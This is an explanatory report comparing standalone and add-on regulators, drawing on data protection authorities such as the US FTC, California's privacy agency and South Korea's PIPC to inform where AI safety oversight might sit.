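# Standalone and Add-on Regulators: What Data Protection Authorities Show About Where AI Safety Oversight Should Sit

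## What standalone and add-on regulators are, and how to compare them

A regulator is a public body that applies a law to the people and firms the law covers. Its staff write detailed rules, carry out inspections, hear complaints, and issue orders or fines to those who break the law. A data protection authority (DPA) is a regulator that enforces a country's law on how companies and government offices collect, use and share personal data, meaning information about people.

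A legislature that decides to regulate a new field must also decide who will regulate it. It can create a standalone regulator, a body for that field alone with its own leadership, budget and staff. Or it can choose an add-on regulator, giving the field to a host agency that already has other duties, such as a telecom regulator, a consumer agency or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against government). Governments now face this choice over artificial intelligence (AI). Data protection offers good evidence because countries have tried both forms and a few have switched. *Understanding the Challenges Data Protection Regulators Face*, a study by Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson of data protection authorities (DPAs) in Africa and Latin America, counts more than sixty countries that enacted or proposed new data protection laws from 2018 to 2022.

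The broadest survey of these bodies is the *2023 GPA Census* (2024) by the Global Privacy Assembly, the DPAs' international association. Seventy-eight authorities answered its questions about 2022. Nearly all handle complaints (94%), and most carry out audits or inspections (90%). Sixty-three supervise both private firms and public bodies, including their own government. Fifty-eight impose fines.

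### From ministry unit to separate body

Real authorities fall along a scale. At one end is a unit inside a ministry, such as Argentina had until 2017. Its Congress voted in 2000 to have the President appoint a data protection director with the Senate's approval. The President vetoed that article on budget grounds, and a year later set up a directorate in the Ministry of Justice whose head the minister could dismiss like any other employee. Eduardo Bertoni, who ran the office from 2016 to 2020 and had long argued for a change, describes these events in a foreword to Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson's study. In 2017 the office moved into a new agency with its own budget, and the President cannot dismiss the agency's director without the agreement of Congress.

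A division of another agency is further along the scale. Its staff answer to the host's head, and the host sets its budget and number of lawyers. A separate body with its own budget, leader and staff is at the far end. Some designs are hard to place. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, was legally part of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, but the Fed had very little control over it in practice. When Congress created the bureau in 2010, it barred the Fed from appointing the bureau's officers, merging it with other units or intervening in its enforcement cases, as Hyman and Kovacic describe in *Why Who Does What Matters*.

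A single scale also blurs two questions that Carrigan and Poole (2015) separate in *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on agency design: how far an agency stands from politicians (vertical structure) and how many jobs it has (horizontal structure). A standalone regulator in the strict sense is distant from politicians and has one job, but many DPAs meet only one of these conditions. Argentina's new agency is independent but also oversees public access to government information. In the Global Privacy Assembly's census, 41 of the 78 authorities had duties under freedom of information laws, 19 under telecommunications law, 13 under human rights or anti-discrimination law and 9 under consumer law. China's arrangement also provides little distance from politicians. According to *Local Privacy Laws in a Globalized World* (2026), its data protection law puts oversight under the State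 Cyberspace Administration, with limited structural independence and no fixed terms.

### Four yardsticks

The cases can be compared on budget, independence, capture and enforcement output. *Data Protection Authorities under the GDPR* (Schütz, 2022) uses similar criteria (independence, resources, powers and practices) to explain how effective DPAs are.

Budget means the money and full-time staff devoted to the field each year. The authorities in the census had budgets from under $1,000 to over $300 million. The second largest was $79 million, and about three in ten were under $1 million. Staff numbers ran from two to more than a thousand. Much of this spread reflects the size and wealth of countries, as Fazlioglu showed in *How DPA Budget and Staffing Levels Mirror National Differences in GDP*, so a fair comparison uses spending per resident or as a share of the economy. FRA, the EU's agency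 for fundamental rights, warns that inadequate resources put both a DPA's mandate and its independence at risk.

Independence comes in two kinds. Formal independence is protection written into law, such as fixed terms, a separate budget, and removal protection, which lets a government dismiss the regulator's head only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Researchers measure it by scoring the clauses of statutes. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Policy Strategy Working Group 1* (2021) reviewed ten international data protection frameworks. Eight explicitly require an impartial or independent authority, but only three address the removal of its members and only two its budget. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is among the strictest, with terms of at least four years and dismissal only for serious misconduct or when a member no longer meets the conditions of the job. National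 laws are less consistent. Data Protection Africa's *How independent are African data protection authorities?* covers 36 countries, of which 11 protect the heads of their DPAs from undue removal, 11 do not, and 14 have laws too unclear to classify. Hanretty and Koop's *Measuring Regulators′ Statutory Independence* (2011) argued that earlier indices had conceptual and methodological flaws, and built a new measure from data on 175 agencies.

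Actual independence is how far a regulator decides without direction from government or industry. Statutes don't show this, so researchers measure it indirectly. For Western Europe, Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, built a proxy from data on the appointment of chief executives. Research reviewed by Carrigan and Poole found that, among central banks in developing countries, how often the governor changes is a better guide to actual independence than any clause granting it. Their review also names the rule of law and the number of political actors who can block a policy change as influences on how freely a regulator works.

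A regulator can be less independent in practice than it is in law, or more. In 1981 President Reagan appointed the pro-industry Michael Connolly general counsel of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that combats job discrimination. The agency's lawsuits fell almost at once, and rose just as abruptly when his tenure ended. Argentina's ministry unit had very little legal protection, yet the government persuaded the EU that the unit acted independently, and the EU accepted Argentina's data protection law as adequate. Independence also reduces accountability. After a crisis at Italy's DPA, a contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum on constitutional law, proposed a European ombudsman to investigate complaints about ethics and finances inside DPAs.

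Regulatory capture is the hardest of the four to measure. A captured regulator serves the firms or the government it should check, but lenient decisions can also come from a weak law, a small staff or an honest view that the firm was right. Analysts therefore rely on indirect signs, including who funds the agency, where its leaders work before and after their terms, and whether it treats powerful organisations more gently than weak ones. In EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), for example, 41 civil society groups asked the European Commission to assess the independence of Ireland's new data protection commissioner, who had been a senior lobbyist for Meta until August 2024. That background is a reason to watch the commissioner's decisions, but it doesn't by itself prove anything about them. According to Carrigan and Poole, there is little systematic evidence for the common charge that agencies funded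 by industry fees become captured.

Enforcement output is the cases a regulator closes, the orders it issues, and the fines it imposes and collects. It is the easiest of the four to count, but the counts can mislead. Authorities in the census reported taking on anywhere from zero to more than 30,000 cases for investigation, partly because they understand the word "investigate" differently. Output also differs from compliance, which is the result enforcement is meant to produce. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) reports that enforcement affects how websites ask for consent, but also that a spillover can raise compliance in countries with inactive DPAs, such as Slovakia.

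### Where the numbers mislead

A quick comparison can be badly wrong. In a hypothetical case, Country A gives data protection to its telecom regulator, while Country B, with four times the population, creates a separate authority.

| | Country A (host agency) | Country B (separate body) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's total budget | $60 million | $8 million |
| Spending on data protection | $3 million | $8 million |
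| Population | 10 million | 40 million |
| Data protection spending per resident | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| Fines imposed in the year | 12, totalling $2.4 million | 3, totalling $90 million |
| Largest single fine | $0.4 million | $85 million |
| Fines collected by year's end | $2 million | $4 million |

A's regulator has a much larger total budget than B's, but it spends most of its $60 million on radio spectrum and phone companies and only $3 million on data protection, which is less than B spends. Per resident, however, A spends more on data protection than B. Global Privacy Assembly (2023) instructed any authority that is a unit of a larger public body to answer its census for the unit alone, particularly on funding, but still cautioned in its report that some of the higher budgets may cover other mandates. Anyone judging an add-on regulator needs the budget for the added field, which the host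 may not publish.

The fines are no better a guide. B's total is more than 37 times A's, but one case accounts for nearly all of it. Suppose B's law sets fines as a share of worldwide turnover and a very large platform has its headquarters there, while A's law caps each fine at $500,000. The gap then comes from the law and the local economy, and may have nothing to do with the form of the regulator. Most of B's total is also uncollected, perhaps because the platform has appealed.

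Both distortions appear in real data. Argentina's Congress set a maximum fine of 100,000 pesos in 2000, when a peso was worth a dollar. Inflation had reduced its value to about $500 by the time Bertoni wrote, so no director of any agency could have imposed large fines under that law. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that many companies put their European headquarters in countries with a light regulatory burden or poorly equipped DPAs, so large firms are not spread randomly across countries.

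The last problem is that countries that choose a separate body may already differ from the others, which is harder to fix with better accounts. Perhaps B created its authority after a scandal, and the public anger that led to the authority also led to the budget and the strict law. The same problem is well studied in central banking. Countries with independent central banks tend to have low inflation, but in rich countries the low inflation has often come first, according to work that Carrigan and Poole cite. Following one country through a switch removes some of the difference, but a switch usually comes with a new law, more money or a new government, and an observer then has to separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the regulator's form.

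### Seven criteria for assigning duties

Hyman and Kovacic, two American law professors who had both worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer and competition agency, approached the choice from the side of the designer. Writing in 2014, they proposed seven criteria for deciding which agency should get which duty:

- Policy coherence: the agency's duties share clients, industries or a way of thinking, and do not conflict.
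- Branding and credibility: staff, courts, legislators and firms can all tell what the agency stands for.
- Capacity and capability: the agency has the people, money and legal powers that its duties demand.
- Resilience: the division of work can adapt when technology or business changes, without years of turf fights.
- Cohesion: units inside the agency cooperate instead of competing for money and prestige.
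- Collateral effects on other regulators: the assignment does not drain other agencies of staff or break up cooperation that already works.
- Political implications: the agency has enough support, among legislators and the public, to survive the opposition it will meet.

They rank political support as most important, then coherence, then capacity and capability. They call the criteria "squishy" and base them on case histories, most of them American. The criteria are most useful as a list of questions to ask about a proposed regulator, since neither a standalone nor an add-on body scores well on all seven.

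### The case for each form

The argument for a standalone regulator starts from the fact that when an agency has more duties than it can carry out, its staff choose which to neglect. Hyman and Kovacic point out that outsiders seldom see that choice. A regulator with one field can still do its job badly, but it cannot quietly move its staff to other work, and any cut the legislature makes to its budget is public. A single mission also makes it clear to recruits, courts and complainants what the agency is for. Carrigan and Poole, drawing on statistical studies of agencies with several jobs, report that unclear priorities reduce employees' focus and effort. But Hyman and Kovacic warn that an agency with one exclusive mandate is more prone to groupthink and tunnel vision.

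A host agency can start sooner because it already has offices, lawyers, investigators and a reputation in the courts, while a new body may spend its early years hiring. Staff in related fields can share information and expertise, and firms deal with fewer agencies. Overseeing many industries also gives an agency some protection against capture, because no single industry dominates its work. A function split off into its own agency can become easier to capture than it was inside the larger one.

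Much of this depends on how the host treats the new field. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson found that threats to a DPA's independence often make its shortage of resources worse, particularly when a parent organisation or the executive controls its budget. The usual remedy for conflicting duties is to give the units separate offices, staff and computer systems, but Carrigan and Poole note that the host can then lose the sharing that justified combining them.

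A government can also switch from one form to the other. When the US Congress passed national securities laws in the early 1930s, it had the FTC enforce them temporarily, then moved the work to a new Securities and Exchange Commission.

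## United States: privacy inside a consumer agency, and California's separate one

The United States has no national data protection authority. The closest equivalent is a division of the Federal Trade Commission, which works mainly under a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that does not mention privacy. Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition. Congress added the ban in 1938 by amending the agency's founding act, according to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

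The FTC took on privacy later. In its report to the Senate on its use of these powers, the FTC (2020) dates its role as chief federal privacy agency from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs credit bureaus' files on people. As business moved online in the 1990s, companies began to publish privacy policies, and the FTC treated breaking them as deception, like any other false claim. In 2015, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court let it treat careless data security as an unfair practice. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, reviewed 47 of these actions and found that they had made a small agency the lead federal enforcer of consumer privacy.

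The method is weak against companies that promise their users little. Bannan and Gambhir (2021), in *Does Data Privacy Need its Own Agency?*, a study for the think tank New America, add that the method assumes people can meaningfully consent to policies they rarely understand. The FTC also shares privacy enforcement with other agencies. The health department enforces the law on medical records, the education department enforces the law on school records, and the telecom regulator enforces the law on unwanted calls.

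### From complaint to consent order

A case usually starts with a news report, a consumer complaint or a tip from a researcher. Staff investigate and make a recommendation, and the commissioners vote. They may issue a complaint when they have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law and that a case would serve the public interest. The FTC can then try the case before its own administrative judge or sue in federal court.

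Most companies settle. In a consent order, the company accepts duties that often last 20 years, such as running a privacy programme and hiring an outside assessor to check it every two years. If the settlement stays inside the agency, the commissioners take public comments before making the order final. If the agency files it in court, a judge has to sign it.

A first offence under the general clause usually carries no fine. The FTC can seek civil penalties when a company breaks an existing order or violates certain narrower laws, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. A consent order therefore serves as a warning that further violations can lead to a fine, but the threat matters only if the FTC detects them.

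The FTC can also write rules, but a 1975 statute adds about 20 steps to the ordinary procedure when the agency uses its general rulemaking power. Rules made under those steps took an average of 5.57 years, according to Bannan and Gambhir. Congress exempted the FTC from the extra steps 12 times between 1993 and 2009, and the resulting rules took 287 days on average. Congress could remove this obstacle with one sentence in a new privacy law, whichever agency enforced it.

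### Forty people out of 1,101

In fiscal year 2019 the FTC had a budget of $311 million and 1,101 staff, about 40 of whom worked on privacy enforcement. Bannan and Gambhir compare that with a 2019 bill by Representatives Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren, which would have created a new agency with about 1,600 staff and $550 million a year. A rival bill by Senator Ron Wyden would have kept privacy enforcement at the FTC and added 175 staff, 150 of them for privacy and technology.

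| | Total staff | Privacy staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2019 | 1,101 | about 40 | $311 million |
| FTC under the Wyden bill | 1,276 | about 190 | about $366 million |
| New agency under the Eshoo-Lofgren bill | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | $550 million |
| FTC, 2027 request | 1,183 | 71 | $426.7 million |

On these figures, the new agency would have had 40 times the FTC's privacy staff. That ratio is too high, because a separate agency needs its own payroll clerks, computer staff and managers, while the FTC's 40 privacy staff could rely on those elsewhere in the FTC. About a quarter of the staff in the FTC's consumer protection work today are support staff. With the same share, the new agency would have had about 1,200 people working on privacy itself, still 30 times as many as the FTC.

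The form of the regulator explains little of this gap. Joseph Simons, the FTC's chairman at the time, estimated that $50 million would pay for 160 more staff, or about $310,000 each. The Eshoo-Lofgren agency would have cost about $340,000 per employee. Congress could have put an equally large privacy staff inside the FTC for nearly the same money, but the sponsors who wanted a large effort also wanted a new agency, and no bill that kept the job at the FTC proposed anything close to that size.

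The FTC thought it was too small. In a second report to the Senate that year, on its resources, the FTC (2020) counted 40 to 45 employees in its privacy division, against about 700 at the British data protection authority and 180 at the Irish one. Both authorities also supervise government bodies, which the FTC does not. The FTC could have moved people from other work, but it feared this would hurt its efforts on coronavirus scams, competition cases and help for small businesses. British competition officials had put 25 to 30 people on a single study of online platforms, while the FTC had about 40 for all its privacy cases, rules, workshops and studies.

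The Federal Trade Commission still claimed more cases and larger fines than any other privacy enforcer in the world. By 2020 it had brought 80 general privacy cases, 70 on data security and 30 under the children's privacy law. The children's cases had led to more than $180 million in penalties. It had also brought 147 cases over the Do Not Call list of people who refuse telemarketing. Those had led to orders totalling $1.7 billion, of which it had collected a little over $160 million.

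In the latest figures, from April 2026, the FTC asked Congress for 71 privacy and identity protection staff and $17.8 million in fiscal 2027. That is 6% of the agency's staff and 4% of its budget, and mergers have more than three times as many people. The 71 may not match the earlier 40 exactly, because other units also handled privacy matters in 2020. The number could also be cut. The agency's plans assumed 2025 funding of $425.7 million, but Congress has since given it $383.6 million for 2026, the sum it had requested in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, which planned for 1,100 staff. By the FTC's own count, the agency had already shrunk from 1,292 staff in 2024 to 1,225 in 2025. Privacy would stay nearly flat, and the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that he needed more money for expensive lawsuits and for antitrust economists,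 lawyers and paralegals.

### The Facebook order

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of misleading users about how much of their data it shared with outside apps and how far they could control it. Facebook settled, and the resulting order, which became final in August 2012, barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to have a reasonable privacy programme.

According to the FTC (2019), Facebook began to breach the order within months. When someone installed an app, Facebook let the app's developer collect data on that person's friends, including friends who had chosen stricter settings. Four months after the order became final, the company removed a notice about this from its main privacy page. In April 2014 it announced it would end the practice, but it gave developers with existing apps another year, and the FTC alleged that some sharing continued until at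 least June 2018. Facebook also enforced its rules on developers unevenly, often depending on whether it profited from a given developer.

One app harvested data on up to 87 million people for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The outside assessors responsible for checking Facebook's compliance had not reported it. Journalists broke the story in March 2018, and the FTC investigated for a year. In July 2019 the commissioners voted 3-2 for a settlement with a $5 billion penalty, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere. The new order lasts 20 years and requires an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify compliance every quarter and faces personal penalties for a false certificate. The assessor now has to gather evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can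 remove an assessor it doesn't trust.

In *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* (2019), the three commissioners in the majority, Simons, Phillips and Wilson, called the Facebook settlement a historic victory and said it far exceeded what the FTC could have won after years of litigation. The judge who approved it noted that the penalty was by far the largest the government had ever obtained on the FTC's behalf, a point the FTC repeated. The fine was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit, according to the Benton Institute's *The FTC Fines Facebook*.

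In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), Chopra, one of the two dissenters, traced the violations to Facebook's business of selling advertising based on its users' behaviour, which he thought the settlement failed to address. He saw Cambridge Analytica's tactics as a small-scale version of Facebook's own. Critics outside the agency objected that the order put no real limit on what Facebook could collect. Investors seemed to agree, since the company's shares rose on the news. Bannan and Gambhir point out that the fine equalled about a month's revenue and that the FTC could have punished the company much sooner.

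The dispute over the amount is hard to settle, because nobody knows what a court would have awarded. The delay is better evidence of how the FTC performed. The alleged breaches started in 2012, and the FTC had an order, an assessor and the power to fine, yet newspapers found the problem. By setting stricter terms for the assessor in 2019, the FTC in effect admitted that the first arrangement was weak. A dedicated agency might have caught the problem earlier, though that is a guess. The FTC's own account does show that its enforcement staff were monitoring orders against Facebook, Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Uber at the same time as orders in other fields, and that it wanted more people for the job.

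Better powers alone did not make the FTC a forceful privacy regulator. For children's privacy, Congress gave it a specific statute and the quick way to write rules. The FTC has used both, and in 2019 it fined YouTube $170 million. Yet the law's original sponsor, Senator Ed Markey, said that settlement would not prevent future violations, and the agency did not follow up a 2019 complaint by more than a dozen advocacy groups that Facebook had tricked children into buying things in games. The FTC's recent penalty totals do not show that it has become more forceful on privacy. In fiscal 2025 it obtained more than $1 billion in consumer protection penalties, but $1 billion of that came from Amazon, over subscriptions that customers had not agreed to. The main children's privacy penalty it reported for the year was $10 million, from Disney.

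### Who captures whom

Bannan and Gambhir question the usual argument that an agency overseeing many industries is harder to capture. The Federal Communications Commission, the telecom regulator, fits that argument, since a 2015 report from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics found extensive capture by the companies it oversees. But the FTC's broad mandate had not kept the technology industry out. Bannan and Gambhir cite a finding that 63% of the FTC's top officials had revolving-door conflicts of interest, having worked for the technology sector before or after their time in office.

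They also doubt that a privacy agency would be a narrow regulator in the relevant sense. The Eshoo-Lofgren bill covered any organisation that collected personal information and sent or received it over the internet, so it would have applied to shops, hospitals and banks as well as the platforms. This is a fair point about the law but a weaker prediction of the agency's daily work, since the biggest cases and the best-paid opposing lawyers would have come from a handful of technology companies. The 63% figure is also limited, since it measures careers, not decisions.

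New agencies have their own problems, including slow starts and exposure to budget cuts. Congress established a board to review the privacy effects of counterterrorism work as an independent agency in 2007, but it had no confirmed members until 2012. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau avoided that delay by using the Treasury's payroll, email and website until it could manage alone. A later director, Mick Mulvaney, asked the staff to cut the bureau's budget by 20%, and a separate agency has no larger host to absorb such a cut.

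Bannan and Gambhir conclude that neither an enlarged FTC nor a new agency is better on all six of their measures, and that Congress could fix most of the weaknesses of either. Their comparison is uneven because they had to judge the FTC on its record and the new agency on a bill. The think tank New America discloses that Facebook and Google are among its donors, but says neither paid for this study. On capacity, one of Hyman and Kovacic's criteria, the two bills differed mostly in how much money their sponsors requested.

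### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

One part of the 2021 comparison no longer holds. The FTC's five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and by statute a president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that the FTC's work was closer to a court's or a legislature's than to the President's. In 2020, in *Seila Law*, the Court refused to extend it to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Bannan and Gambhir therefore saw a trade-off between a commission like the FTC, which could be independent but slow because three commissioners had to agree, and a single director, who could act quickly but would answer to the President. All three bills they studied for a new agency gave its single director removal protection,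 which *Seila Law* had already made unconstitutional.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, who had been the other dissenter in the Facebook vote. He alleged no neglect or misconduct and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case.

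On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6-3 for the President in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, so officers who use that power must answer to the President, and they do so only if the President can dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues in federal court, all of which the majority counted as executive work. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the Constitution has no specific provision on removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

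The decision itself covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for Congress, concludes that similar protections at dozens of other commissions are now on "precarious legal footing", because most of them also regulate private parties. The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protection for its governors, citing the central bank's distinct history.

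The FTC has largely lost its formal independence. Commissioners still have seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party, but a president can now dismiss any of them and is free to leave the seats empty. By April 2026 only two commissioners were in office, both Republicans. Their budget request asks for money "to effectively pursue President Trump's agenda", and Ferguson told a House committee that the agency was helping to meet the President's goal of a smaller government, according to the FTC. The agency's independence in practice was already incomplete before the ruling, since the President picks the chair. But minority commissioners used to leave a public record of disagreement that others could use later, and with only Republicans in office, the commission has no minority members to do so. In 2007 Pamela Jones Harbour was the only commissioner to vote against Google's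 purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick, partly on privacy grounds, and government lawyers and academics were citing her dissent in 2020.

The ruling also takes away the FTC's main structural advantage over a new agency. Any federal body that enforced a privacy law against companies would almost certainly have leaders whom the President could fire, whether Congress called it a commission or a bureau. European law, by contrast, protects the leaders of data protection authorities against dismissal. Congress could still require a quorum, which would let the Senate stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm members, or a supermajority that needs at least one vote from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it from acting.

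### California's agency and its attorney general

The federal ruling does not apply to state governments such as California's. The state's legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act in 2018 and gave enforcement to the attorney general. In November 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the law and created a dedicated regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The attorney general can still enforce the law in court, so California now has both an add-on enforcer and a standalone one.

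The agency has a five-member board. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the attorney general, the state senate's rules committee and the speaker of the assembly appoint one each. Members serve for at most eight years, and whoever appointed them can dismiss them without cause. They have less protection against dismissal than FTC commissioners had on paper before 2026, but no single politician can replace the whole board.

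Proposition 24 also set the agency's funding in law at $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living, or a little over 25 cents per Californian. The FTC's $17.8 million for privacy comes to about 5 cents per American, or about 9 cents with a proportionate share of its support costs. The attorney general's privacy lawyers belong to a department that also prosecutes crimes, brings antitrust cases and defends the state in court, so an outsider cannot easily estimate how much is spent on their work.

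The attorney general got results sooner than the new agency. The office's first public settlement under the law came in August 2022, when the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million for selling customers' data without telling them and ignoring their requests to opt out. The delivery company DoorDash paid $375,000 in 2024, and the health website Healthline paid $1.55 million in July 2025. The new agency first had to hire staff and write rules. It imposed its first penalty under the main privacy law in March 2025, more than four years after the vote, fining the carmaker Honda $632,500, partly for demanding too much information from people who wanted to opt out. It then fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder $345,178 in May and the farm-supply chain Tractor Supply $1.35 million in September.

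All of these sums are small compared with the FTC's largest. California's law sets penalties of $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 for intentional violations and those involving children, before adjustment for inflation, and both enforcers mostly settle. The agency has written detailed rules, which the attorney general's office had less time to do, including a set finished in September 2025 on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions. The attorney general was already bringing cases under the law while the agency was still setting itself up. To manage the overlap, the statute requires the agency to pause a case if the attorney general asks, and bars the attorney general from suing over a violation once the agency has issued a decision on it.

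## South Korea: from a telecom regulator and ministries to one commission

Until August 2020, South Korea's system for enforcing privacy law was more complicated than California's, where two bodies enforce the same law. South Korea then moved most enforcement to a commission that had mainly given advice. The limit on fines stayed the same for the next three years, so Korea offers a closer test of the effect of a regulator's form than most countries do.

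The Personal Information Protection Act of 2011 covers companies and public offices, and it created the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). The PIPC reviewed policy and mediated disputes but could not punish anyone. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety enforced the act. The telecom regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, enforced a separate law for online services, the Network Act. The Financial Services Commission oversaw credit data. A shop with a website could therefore have the ministry overseeing its in-store customers' data and the telecom regulator overseeing its online customers' data.

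### Why the EU talks stalled

The EU lets personal data flow freely to an outside country only after the European Commission finds that country's protection "adequate", meaning essentially equivalent to the EU's. Korea started the process in 2015. Meyer writes in *South Korea's EU adequacy decision rests on new legislative proposals* that it stalled because the interior ministry had enforcement powers but was part of the government, while the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) was independent enough for the EU but had no such powers.

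Korean officials then tried for a partial decision under the Network Act alone, because the telecom regulator was independent and could impose fines. That also failed. Although the Act covered most big companies' online business inside Korea, it would have covered little of the data that Europeans sent there. In November 2018, lawmakers proposed giving the PIPC the enforcement work of the other two bodies.

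Trade was a large part of the motive. Korean exporters wanted to avoid the costly paperwork required for each transfer of European data, and Korea and the EU traded goods and services worth nearly €90 billion. The European Commission's press release *Data protection* (2021) called the reform "a major step in the adequacy talks". The EU adopted its decision in December 2021, sixteen months after the reform took effect. The Korean comparison is a little cleaner because the push came from abroad rather than from a scandal.

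### What moved and what stayed

On 5 August 2020 the PIPC became a ministerial-level agency under the prime minister, with authority over its own organisation, personnel and budget, according to Kim (2020), in *Personal Information Protection Commission Officially Launched as Ministerial-Level Agency on the 5th*. It took over policy, inspections, fines and dispute mediation from the interior ministry and the telecom regulator. It also took over the financial regulator's investigations into how ordinary commercial businesses handle credit data. It started with 154 posts in 14 divisions, which it filled with staff from the old bodies and recruits from other ministries. The first chair, Yoon Jong-in, had been vice minister of the interior.

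The merger was incomplete. The Financial Services Commission still administers the credit information law, and the telecom regulator kept responsibility for location data. In *A study on the Development Plan of Personal Information Protection System*, Joo, Choi and colleagues (2024) argue that this split leaves businesses with duplicate rules and citizens with slower remedies. They see no good reason for it, since the British, Canadian and Australian privacy regulators all deal with credit data.

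The PIPC also promotes the use of data. The amendments that gave it enforcement powers also loosened the rules on using pseudonymised data (records with the direct identifiers removed) for statistics and research. It planned to spend 8.7 billion won of its 64.6 billion won budget for 2025 on research and development, according to Asia Economy's *Personal Information Protection Commission Allocates 64.6 Billion KRW Budget for 2025* (2024). The PIPC is structurally a standalone regulator, but some of its staff help companies use data while others enforce the rules on that data.

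### Before and after in figures

Staff numbers are the hardest to compare because three bodies shared this work before 2020, and two of them had many other duties. The PIPC had 154 staff, including 32 who worked on investigations, 40 legal experts and 40 technology specialists, according to the adequacy decision (European Commission, 2022).

The PIPC's budget was 36.8 billion won for 2021, its first full year (Kim, 2020, *Personal Information Protection Commission Secures 36.8 Billion KRW Budget for Next Year*). It rose to 72.9 billion won in 2026, and the PIPC has proposed 99.6 billion won for 2027 (Money Today, 2026, *Personal Information Protection Commission's budget for next year*). The 2027 proposal includes 15.8 billion won from a new fund, mostly to reward people who report leaks. The proposed increase over 2026 is about 37% with the fund and about 15% without it.

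The PIPC's 2026 budget is about $48 million at the June 2026 exchange rate of about $650,000 per billion won. That is roughly 90 cents per resident, compared with about 5 cents for the FTC's privacy work and a little over 25 cents for California's agency. Some of the difference comes from the PIPC's wider remit, which includes supervising public bodies and funding research.

The PIPC's caseload rose modestly at first, from 419 cases in 2019 to 502 in 2020, while dispute mediations rose from 352 to 431 (Koo, 2021, *"20% Increase in Agenda Processing Cases" Personal Information Commission Publishes Annual Report*). These figures reveal little about enforcement, because the PIPC had no power to impose sanctions in 2019 and the old arrangement lasted for seven months of 2020.

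In 2025 the PIPC closed 227 investigations with sanctions. It imposed 40 fines totaling 167.7 billion won and 125 smaller administrative penalties totaling 587 million won, according to Asia Economy's *Personal Information Leaks Surge 46% Last Year... Fines Soar 2.7 Times* (2026). One fine, on the mobile carrier SK Telecom, made up 80% of the amount fined. The other 39 came to about 33 billion won, a little over half of what the PIPC imposed in 2024.

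The largest fines have changed far more than the number of cases:

| Company and year | Regulator | Fine (billion won) | Ceiling in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpark, 2016 | Telecom regulator | 4.48 | 3% of related sales |
| WeMakePrice, 2019 | Telecom regulator | 1.85 | 3% of related sales |
| Google, 2022 | PIPC | 69.2 | 3% of related sales |
| Meta, 2022 | PIPC | 30.8 | 3% of related sales |
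| SK Telecom, 2025 | PIPC | 134.8 | 3% of total sales |
| Coupang, 2026 | PIPC | 624.7 | 3% of total sales |

Most fines are far smaller than these. In one batch from March 2023, PIPC (2023) listed fines of 696 million won for McDonald's Korea and 98 million won for Samsung Securities, and the smallest was under 4 million won, about $2,500. A company that defies a corrective order faces a penalty of at most 50 million won, and EU regulators doubted that this would deter a large firm.

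### Same ceiling, different regulator

The telecom regulator's fines are best compared with the PIPC's fines up to 2022, because both were capped at 3% of the sales related to the violation. The telecom regulator's largest fine was 4.48 billion won, imposed on the online retailer Interpark after a hack. The PIPC exceeded that before the end of 2020, when it fined a single company 6.7 billion won.

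Two years later the commission fined Google and Meta a combined 100 billion won for collecting data on people's online behaviour for targeted advertising without valid consent. Google had set consent as the default and hidden the alternatives behind a "more options" button. Meta had put 694 lines of terms in a box that showed five lines at a time, according to the Korea Insurance Development Institute (KIDI, 2025). Google's fine alone was 15 times the telecom regulator's largest fine. The case involved no leak, so neither a higher ceiling on fines nor a bigger breach can explain the increase.

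The new regulator is the obvious explanation, but it is less clear which of its features mattered. Claude Moraes, who chaired the European Parliament committee that followed the talks, considered the telecom regulator independent and its powers adequate, so the PIPC had no obvious legal advantage in overseeing online companies. It did not have more investigators either. Joo and colleagues cite a trade press report that its investigations rose 1.6-fold from 2020 to 2021 while the number of investigators did not change. The remaining explanation is attention, because privacy was the main job of the PIPC's nine commissioners but one of many for the telecom regulator.

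Timing could also be the explanation, since European authorities were pursuing the same American platforms in these years and the telecom regulator might have followed their lead if it had kept the job. The Korean record cannot rule that out. Two companies with enormous sales are also weak evidence for a general claim.

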